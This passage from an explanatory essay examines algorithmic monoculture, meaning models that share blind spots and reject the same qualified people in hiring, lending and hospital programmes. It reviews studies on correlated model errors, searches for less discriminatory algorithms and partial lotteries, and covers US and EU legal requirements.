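The pymetrics results also don't test the claim about near-optimal models, which concerns many models of one task, like those in the hospital study that all rejected some of the same patients. The 495 pymetrics models were trained for different jobs, and someone who would make a poor accountant may be an excellent salesperson. So although at least 52 models accepted each person, accurate models for a particular job could still all reject some of the same qualified people. To check, pymetrics would need to train many equally accurate models for that job and find out how the people they all rejected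 would have performed.

### Repeating the test among qualified people

The comparison is much more informative when the auditor has evidence about who is qualified. Suppose each of three employers rejects 30 percent of its qualified applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 2.7 percent of the qualified people who applied to all three would be rejected by all three, or about 14 out of 500. If the auditor finds 75, the employers are making many of the same mistakes.

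Qualified people who only just meet the standard are harder to recognise as qualified. Comparing people of similar measured ability reduces this problem. Any remaining difference could come from the features, the recorded outcomes or a habit shared by recruiters, so finding the cause still requires the earlier checks.

Evidence about ability could come from people who did similar work for an employer outside the group, or from cases where recruiters overrode the model. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications to read shortlisted between 18 and 31 percent of the candidates in the bottom half of the ranking. But recruiters may have had good reasons for their choices that the data don't record, so a small number of trial hires chosen at random would be better evidence.

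### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers can also use general-purpose language models to read résumés. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from different companies make many of the same errors, so buying from different companies may not prevent repeated mistakes.

They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. If models picked at random among the wrong options, they would agree 13 percent of the time on the first set and 33 percent on the second. The actual averages were 42 and 60 percent.

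Random guessing is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options that attract 70, 20 and 10 percent of mistakes. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong will agree 54 percent of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions themselves, just as part of the agreement in rejections may come from differences in applicants' ability.

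Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and design. This fits the proof by Black and colleagues that as models get closer to the best possible predictor, they also get closer to one another. An employer who switches between two of the most accurate models may therefore gain less variety than one who switches between two mediocre models.

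In the third test, 20 language models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. The researchers also rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and calculated the difference between each model's rating and theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation could be due to errors in the human ratings. If a person underrates a résumé, every model that rates it correctly will appear to overrate it by the same amount.

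Kim, Garg and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none, since every firm would interview the same quarter. The researchers note that some of those left out may be unsuitable. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

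### When the number of jobs is fixed

Critics argue that algorithmic monoculture can shut people out of a whole sector. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists several names for this problem, including "systemic exclusion" (Creel and Hellman) and "algorithmic blackballing" (Ajunwa). In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) object that if employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, the same number of people will be left without one whichever algorithms the employers use.

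In this model, each applicant has a true value, and firms see only an estimate of it that includes random error. With a shared algorithm, all firms use the same estimate, so an applicant gets a job if it is above the cut-off. With separate algorithms, each firm's error is independent, and an applicant gets a job if their highest estimate is above the cut-off. The cut-off is higher in the second case because applicants have more chances to clear it.

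A shared algorithm changes who gets the jobs. Peng and Garg simulate a market with 1,000 applicants for 500 openings at 25 firms. In a market of that size, if applicants' true value follows a bell curve and the errors in estimating it have half its standard deviation, a shared algorithm leaves out about 74 of the best 500 applicants and hires weaker ones in their place. Peng and Garg prove that with separate algorithms and enough firms, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants if very large errors are rare enough. So their model supports part of the critics' case, since a shared algorithm excludes more of the qualified applicants even though the total number excluded stays the same.

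A shared algorithm also has advantages for applicants. Anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice. With separate algorithms, people who can send more applications have a larger advantage. Kim, Garg and colleagues found similar effects in simulations with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same language model. Under that shared model, someone who made 30 applications was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who made one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

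Peng and Garg state that their results don't address biases that a shared algorithm could spread. In their model, separate algorithms help good applicants only because the algorithms' errors are independent. If every firm relies on the same misleading credit file or work history, they will all underestimate the applicant, and using 25 algorithms will help much less.

### Does being screened out matter by itself?

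Hedden and Raghavan (2026) extend the defence in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, pointing out that a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by the next, even if both use the same ranking. If the first firm hires the top-ranked candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list.

When firms rank applicants differently, who misses out can depend on luck. Suppose Firm 1 and Firm 2 have one job each. Firm 1 prefers A to B to C, and Firm 2 prefers A to C to B. If Firm 1 hires first, it takes A, Firm 2 takes C, and B is left without a job. If Firm 2 hires first, it takes A, Firm 1 takes B, and C is left without a job.

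Hedden and Raghavan also reject the argument that a group is safer under many algorithms because all of them would have to be biased against it to exclude it. If each firm has one job and a different favourite, a candidate can come second in every ranking and still get no job. Whether one algorithm or many is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on the algorithms. Having many is safer if each is extremely biased against some group, but the group differs between algorithms.

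In a different reply, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that an applicant whom an algorithm screens out before any human sees the application has had no real chance at the job. People excluded everywhere in this way could reasonably object if there were a cheap alternative, such as letting some applications through at random. Hedden and Raghavan compare the applicant to a team that misses the playoffs but had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but think human consideration is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

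The comparison with sport seems weakest when the screening is wrong, because a team that misses the playoffs has lost matches, whereas a qualified applicant may be rejected for a reason unrelated to the job. But Hedden and Raghavan are right that letting more people through the first stage doesn't create more jobs. The pymetrics study measured only that first stage, where the number of recommendations isn't fixed, so it can't show how many people ended up unemployed.

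Hedden and Raghavan note that firms using the same ranking could all pursue the same candidates and leave some positions unfilled. They doubt that a shared algorithm would keep the same people jobless year after year, because any decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent performance. But the pymetrics models relied on game results, which a new qualification might not change.

The argument about fixed numbers is less convincing for loans. Hedden and Raghavan suggest it roughly applies there too, since lenders have a limited amount of money. But the lender in the earlier examples approves everyone above a threshold and doesn't run out of money. If ten such lenders used the same credit files, all ten would reject the 700 good borrowers with short files, and no one else would get a loan in their place.

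### The simulation reported in October 2026

In the Russian news report *Один ИИ для всех работодателей оказался не так опасен, как считалось* ("One AI for all employers turned out less dangerous than thought"), Antipov (2026) describes a hiring simulation with 1,000 candidates but does not name the researchers. The simulation's design and findings match Hedden and Raghavan's paper.

Hedden and Raghavan drew each candidate's true value from a bell curve and added errors with half that curve's standard deviation. They compared three ways of hiring, each averaged over 1,000 runs: all firms shared one estimate of each candidate, each firm had its own estimate, or all firms used the average of the separate estimates. The average produced the best hires, closely followed by separate estimates, with the single shared estimate some way behind.

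Averaging works well here because the errors are independent. On the reliability measure used earlier for test scores, one estimate has a reliability of 0.80 and the average of ten has 0.98. If half of the error variance came from faults in the features that all firms share, averaging any number of estimates could not raise the reliability above 0.89. Hedden and Raghavan accept that real errors are correlated, and that combining every firm's data and tests into one system may cost too much.

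They find exploration the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm. If everyone always chooses the option that looks best, a good option with an unlucky start may never be tried again. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that learn only from their own choices are more likely than one group that shares everything to generate the evidence needed to identify the better of two options. In a hiring simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate algorithms similarly chose better people over time than a single algorithm of equal quality, though pooling all the initial information did better still.

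Antipov's report goes further, saying that losing independent judgements could be more dangerous in the long run than mass automated rejection. Hedden and Raghavan are less worried, partly because many platforms experiment deliberately and partly because a firm can profit by finding good candidates its competitors overlook. That incentive works only if the firm can discover that those candidates are good. A firm with no one like them in its records would have to pay for new information or hire a few on trial.

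## Choosing a remedy

Different causes of wrongful rejection need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can do harm. More records only made the lender more confident in rejecting applicants with short files, and adding neighbourhood to the arrest model made its predictions of behaviour worse.

| Cause | Remedy | Who bears the cost | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance | More records of similar people | The lender, if the extra loans lose money | Retrained models reject fewer qualified people and agree more |
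| Label bias | A better outcome measure | The organisation, and people whom the old measure favoured | People with equal scores do equally well on an independent measure |
| Uninformative features | A new variable | The organisation, and applicants who give up privacy or lose an approval | The model approves more qualified people in held-back cases |
| Missing outcomes | Trial approvals | The lender, and borrowers who default | The group's true rate is clearly above or below the threshold |

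None of these remedies helps someone rejected because of chance or a shortage of places. The options then are to add places or find a fairer way to decide who misses out.

### What the remedies cost

When a lender has wrongly rejected a group, making loans to gather more records can earn a profit. A lender with 25 past cases has a 16 percent chance of rejecting the group that repays 85 percent of the time. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about 490 cases would make that mistake very unlikely. Each loan to this group earns 0.25 units on average, so the extra 465 loans would earn about 116 units. But the lender doesn't know the true repayment rate in advance, and if it were 70 percent, the same loans would lose over 230 units. Lending in stages limits this risk. At a 70 percent repayment rate, a first batch of 100 loans would lose about 50 units, and its results would wrongly support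 approval less than 2 percent of the time.

Correcting a biased label can also make money. In the example where the lender's files list repaid loans as defaults, checking a few hundred bank statements would let the lender approve a profitable group that it now rejects. A hospital may face a trade-off. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the illness model's top-ranked patients accounted for about a quarter less spending than the cost model's. If a hospital that runs its programme to save money switched labels, the programme would cover patients who account for less of its spending, and some expensive but less sick patients would lose their places.

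Testing a new variable often requires trial approvals too. To test the rent records, the lender could lend to 180 randomly chosen short-file applicants, roughly 90 from each half of the group. It would lose about 90 units, well below what it could earn by using the records on the next thousand applicants, unless the records are expensive. If the lender checked the rent records before making the trial loans, it could choose 90 borrowers from the better half and 30 from the other. The expected gain on the 90 would cover the expected loss on the 30.

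A trial can hurt borrowers as well as the lender. About 54 of the 180 would default and end up with a worse credit record, which is a reason to keep trial loans small. A trial is still a success if it shows that the lender was right to reject the group.

### Averaging models or drawing one at random

Suppose every near-optimal model scores an applicant below the lender's threshold of 0.80. Averaging the scores, with any weights, also gives a result below 0.80, so the lender still rejects him. If the lender instead picks one of the models at random, his chance of approval is zero because none of them approves him.

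When people compete for places, averaging the models' scores can help a consistent runner-up. Suppose there is one place and two models. The first scores Ana 0.9, Ben 0.1 and Cara 0.8, and the second scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Neither model selects Cara, but her average of 0.8 is higher than the others' 0.5. Averaging can't help someone if the same rivals score higher in every model and there are enough of them to fill all the places, because those rivals also have higher averages.

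Jain and colleagues report Creel and Hellman's suggestion that decision-makers each draw a near-optimal model at random, so that they don't all reject the same people. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object that a rejected applicant could get a loan by reapplying until a favourable model came up. A lender could prevent that by reusing an applicant's first draw whenever they reapply. Either way, random drawing only helps people whom at least one of the models would approve.

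### How far a search for a less discriminatory model can go

US discrimination law gives companies a reason to compare equally good models. In a disparate-impact case, a plaintiff shows that a neutral-looking policy produces a gap between legally protected groups, such as women and men. The company can defend the policy as a business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, which meets the same need with a smaller gap.

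Gillis and colleagues developed an exact search for such alternatives among linear models. It looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups, considering only models that reject no more of the good borrowers and approve no more of the bad ones than the lender's current model does. If the search runs to completion, it can also prove that no linear model meeting those conditions has a smaller gap on that data set, as it did in 14 of 18 audits.

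One audit used credit data from the scoring company FICO to compare applicants with and without thin files. The search found a fairer model that narrowed the gap between the two groups' rejection rates for good borrowers from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. But that model still rejected 50.9 percent of good borrowers overall, down from 52.3 percent. The better-treated group's rejection rate must therefore have risen, unless the worse-treated group made up less than about 13 percent of good borrowers. The improvements held up on new data in 15 of the 18 audits.

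Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine the theoretical limits of such a search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They prove that unless the current model is already very accurate, some other rule would equalise selection rates without losing utility. For example, a lender might have two groups of 50,000 applicants, of whom 90 and 80 percent would repay. If each repaid loan earns one unit, a perfect model would earn 85,000 units. Rejecting 5,000 applicants in the first group who would have repaid would equalise the approval rates and still earn 80,000 units. A lender that now earns less than 94 percent of what a perfect model would earn could therefore, in principle, close the gap without losing profit.

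That rule requires knowing who will repay, a weakness it shares with the equal-utility benchmark from the hospital study. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to reach every combination of utility and gap their theorem allows. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is computationally hard in general, although a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a rule very close to it.

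The researchers trained many similar models, kept the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set and tested it on new data. Choosing from 100 models reduced the gap in the Adult income data by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model and how they varied it. Utility also rose slightly for random forests. The search made no significant difference in the much smaller German credit data, where the gap was already tiny.

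The model chosen using the evaluation set often wasn't the best on new data. On the Adult data, it had the smallest gap on new data between 30 and 73 percent of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later looks fairer. They also show that a court can't rely on measured performance alone, because a sufficiently flexible rule can be perfectly accurate on one data set and have no gap on another by memorising the people in them.

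*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough for a less discriminatory model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people involved in fair lending, finds that US lenders generally do some testing for discrimination but differ widely in how they search for alternatives.

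These searches usually keep the data and the prediction target fixed, which is their main limitation when every model shares a blind spot. Laufer and colleagues do so deliberately and note that a plaintiff could challenge either one. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues for making the search compulsory but adds that finding a better model shouldn't excuse a fundamentally flawed one. An auditor who finds no better model should therefore repeat the search with new features and a prediction target that has been checked, because the first search may only have confirmed that every model shares the same fault.

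### Giving some places by lottery

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes a partial lottery. The decision-maker gives most of the places to the people with the highest scores, then fills the rest by lottery among the people ranked next, with better odds for higher scores.

Jain and colleagues tested this in their 2025 hospital study, with 250 places for 1,000 patients, 320 of whom were qualified. The table compares two versions of the partial lottery with two lotteries that include everyone. The first row shows the average for the near-optimal models.

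| Method | Places given outright | Lottery pool | Share of places going to qualified patients | Agreement between two selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores only | 250 | None | 87.6% | 0.98 |
| Partial lottery | about 187 | next 125 patients | 86.9% | 0.94 |
| Wider partial lottery | 125 | next 250 patients | 83.4% | 0.88 |
| Lottery for everyone, gentle weights | 0 | all 1,000 patients | 85.1% | 0.89 |
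| Lottery for everyone, steep weights | 0 | all 1,000 patients | 86.6% | 0.93 |

The partial lottery enrols about two fewer qualified patients than selection by top score, and the wider version about ten fewer. The lower agreement follows almost entirely from the size of the pool. In the partial lottery, 125 patients have roughly an even chance of being enrolled, so two draws give different results for about half of them, or 6 percent of all patients. Agreement is therefore 0.94, and the same calculation gives 0.88 for the wider version. These figures don't show whether the models had misjudged the patients who gained.

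The partial lottery helps people whom the model narrowly rejects, but a blind spot shared by the models can put someone much further down the ranking. Anyone ranked below about 312 has no chance in the partial lottery, and the wider version excludes anyone ranked below 375. A typical model ranks about 18 of the 320 qualified patients in the bottom half, so neither version can help them.

The lotteries for everyone reach these patients only in a formal sense. Each patient's weight in the draw is

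weight = rᵛ / (1 + rᵛ)

where r is the odds of being qualified, according to the model, divided by 3, and v sets how steeply the weight rises with the score. With gentle weights (v = 2), a patient whom the model scores at 0.95 has about 700 times the weight of one it scores at 0.10. With steep weights (v = 5), the ratio is about 14 million. That lottery costs little because it gives people with low scores practically no chance. If a low score is wrong, the weights repeat the mistake.

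Jain and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that the partial lottery beat all their ways of varying the model on every fairness measure. With 250 places and 550 qualified patients, two selections from the lottery agreed 94 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when the features varied. Varying the features also produced a selection with a smaller racial gap in illness.

### Lotteries based on uncertainty

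Jain, Creel and Wilson also tested lotteries on Swiss data about who would stay unemployed for at least a year, with places for a quarter of the people. When they gave out half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off, the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed that long fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from about 63 percent.

A second design uses disagreement between 11 models trained on different samples. Everyone whom all 11 selected received a place, and the other places went by lottery, with each person weighted by the share of models that selected them. For random forests, the loss was only 0.2 points. But a person whom every model rejects has a weight of zero, so this design still excludes qualified people whom all the models wrongly reject.

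A third design holds a lottery for outliers, people unlike anyone in the training data. It takes the places that would have gone to high-scoring outliers and assigns them at random among all outliers, whatever their scores. Someone whom every model rejects can win a place this way, but the chance is small. On average the lottery covered about 2 percent of the places and 20 percent of the people, which in the hospital example would mean 5 places for 200 patients. It would also miss the lender's short-file applicants, who are not outliers because there are a thousand of them.

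A simpler way to reach people with low scores is to set aside a few places and fill them by lottery. If the hospital gave 240 places to the patients with the highest scores and drew the last 10 from the other 760, each of those 760 would have a 1.3 percent chance. The programme would enrol at most about seven fewer qualified patients. Few people would benefit directly, but an employer could also use these places as trial approvals to learn how people with low scores perform.

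### Are lotteries fair?

The philosophical case for lotteries comes from John Broome. For him, a person has a claim to something when fairness requires that they get it, for example because of need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright ignores the other's claim, whereas a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome argues that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have a chance too. Jain, Creel and Wilson give the example of two patients with survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

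The main objection is that a lottery turns away some people with stronger claims. Brad Hooker imagines a draw in which someone who would otherwise lose a finger wins the medicine and someone else dies. Jain, Creel and Wilson accept this objection, so they leave very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. Even so, about 62 hospital patients who would have been certain of a place enter the partial lottery, and roughly half of them lose it. This seems acceptable if their scores are barely higher than those of the people who replace them. The wider version is harder to defend because the additional losses are much larger.

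Lotteries also reduce the risk that every decision-maker rejects the same person. In simulations where several decision-makers each had a slightly different estimate of people's claims, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility by 2 percent cut the rate of systemic rejection by more than 20 percent. The simulations assumed that errors in the estimates were small and random, but if every decision-maker badly underrates the same person, that person is left out of every lottery pool.

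Jain, Creel and Wilson think lotteries are wrong in criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant on the facts and defendants don't compete for acquittals. Lotteries are also a poor way to allocate loans that aren't scarce. The lender's 1,000 applicants don't compete with one another, so the only good reason to approve some of them at random is to learn from the results.

### Sending cases to human reviewers

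A reviewer can help if they have information the models lack, as when a loan officer sees rent receipts. The evidence on whether reviewers correct models' mistakes in practice is mixed. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study corrected some of the models' shared mistakes but made others. The hospital's doctors did little to correct its cost-based scores.

Reviewers also have limited time. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the models rejected about 1,000 applications for an average position. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 84 hours.

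Reviewing only the cases on which models disagree saves time but misses the errors that all the models share. An organisation should therefore also review a random sample of the people whom every model rejects. Suppose 5 percent of them are qualified and a reviewer with extra information can recognise half of those. The reviewer would then find at least one qualified person in a sample of 100 about 92 percent of the time. The review itself would help very few people, so the aim would be to find a pattern that the organisation can fix for everyone.

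To find out whether the review works, the organisation needs to follow people whom reviewers accepted and a random sample of those they left rejected. If both groups do equally well, the reviewers aren't adding useful information. Inconsistent reviewers also can't replace a lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson point out that social biases can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups even though judges often disagree about the same case.

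### What US law requires

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directs federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further and removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

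On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau over that change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second lawsuit over the rule. The new rule also bans some credit programmes designed to reduce racial and other disparities, so a lender planning trial approvals for a particular racial group would need legal advice. Choosing applicants by the length of their credit files doesn't require using race.

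An executive order can't repeal a statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows disparate-impact claims about employment, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Gillis and colleagues note that there is no equivalent ruling for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it is less certain whether the claims are allowed for other loans.

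Even when fully enforced, the doctrine doesn't require a company to test for shared blind spots, meaning qualified people whom all its models reject. A claim starts with a gap between protected groups, and there might not be one if every model rejected the same 20 percent of qualified people in each group. The four-fifths rule for hiring has the same limitation. If there is a gap, a plaintiff could argue that better data or a different target would reduce it.

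### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with data more directly. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring and in access to essential services. Article 10 requires the data for these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. The companies that develop the systems must examine the data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify any gaps that would prevent compliance. An employer that buys a system has a narrower duty to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

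The original Act applies these rules from August 2, 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively. The legislature was still considering the proposal when *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* was written for a June 2026 conference, so providers should check the current consolidated text for the dates in force.

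Article 10 comes closer than US law to requiring the checks described here, because biased labels and missing outcomes are faults in the data whichever group they affect. But it doesn't require providers to build many models or count the qualified people whom all of them reject. The EU's harmonised standards could add such a test, and providers that follow those standards are presumed to comply. The standards were running late, with publication expected no earlier than mid-2026.
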